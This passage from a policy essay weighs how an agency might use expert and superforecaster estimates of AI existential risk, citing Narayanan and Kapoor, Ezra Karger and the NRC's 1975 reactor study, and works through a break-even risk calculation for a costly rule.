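An argument that gives no number can still rest on a judgment about probability, as when Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain. The commenter accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if it is high. This is the strongest reply, because an agency that tested its rule only against a negligible risk would be favoring one side without saying so.

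Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the 2022 tournament, offers a different defense in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Governments have surveyed forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, and he thinks they would benefit from tracking beliefs about existential risk in the same way. The comparison is limited because inflation forecasts, unlike those of existential risk, can soon be checked against what happened. But officials could at least learn from a sudden rise in one panel's median that something had changed experts' minds.

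A useful analysis can also produce a bad total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disowned the overall risk figures in its 1975 reactor study but still called the study a substantial advance because it mapped the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident.

The two sides are closer on what a public document should contain. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They want officials to ignore a survey that reports only researchers' combined answers. They also support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check. The paper on the AI researchers' survey says that researchers' forecasts should be one source among several, alongside trends in hardware and AI capabilities. Both sides could probably accept most of the draft if the agency attached the forecasters' reasons, but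 they would still disagree about using item two to justify a costly restriction.

An agency could avoid choosing a probability by calculating the risk at which its rule would break even. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. If the agency values each death avoided at $10 million, the rule is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds about 1 in 800,000. Even the sceptics' estimate for a worse disaster is nearly a thousand times that threshold.

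The argument would then depend on whether the rule removes a tenth of the risk, and there is less evidence about that than about the risk itself. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to compare outcomes with and without practical precautions, but the catastrophes they asked about could be far smaller than this one.
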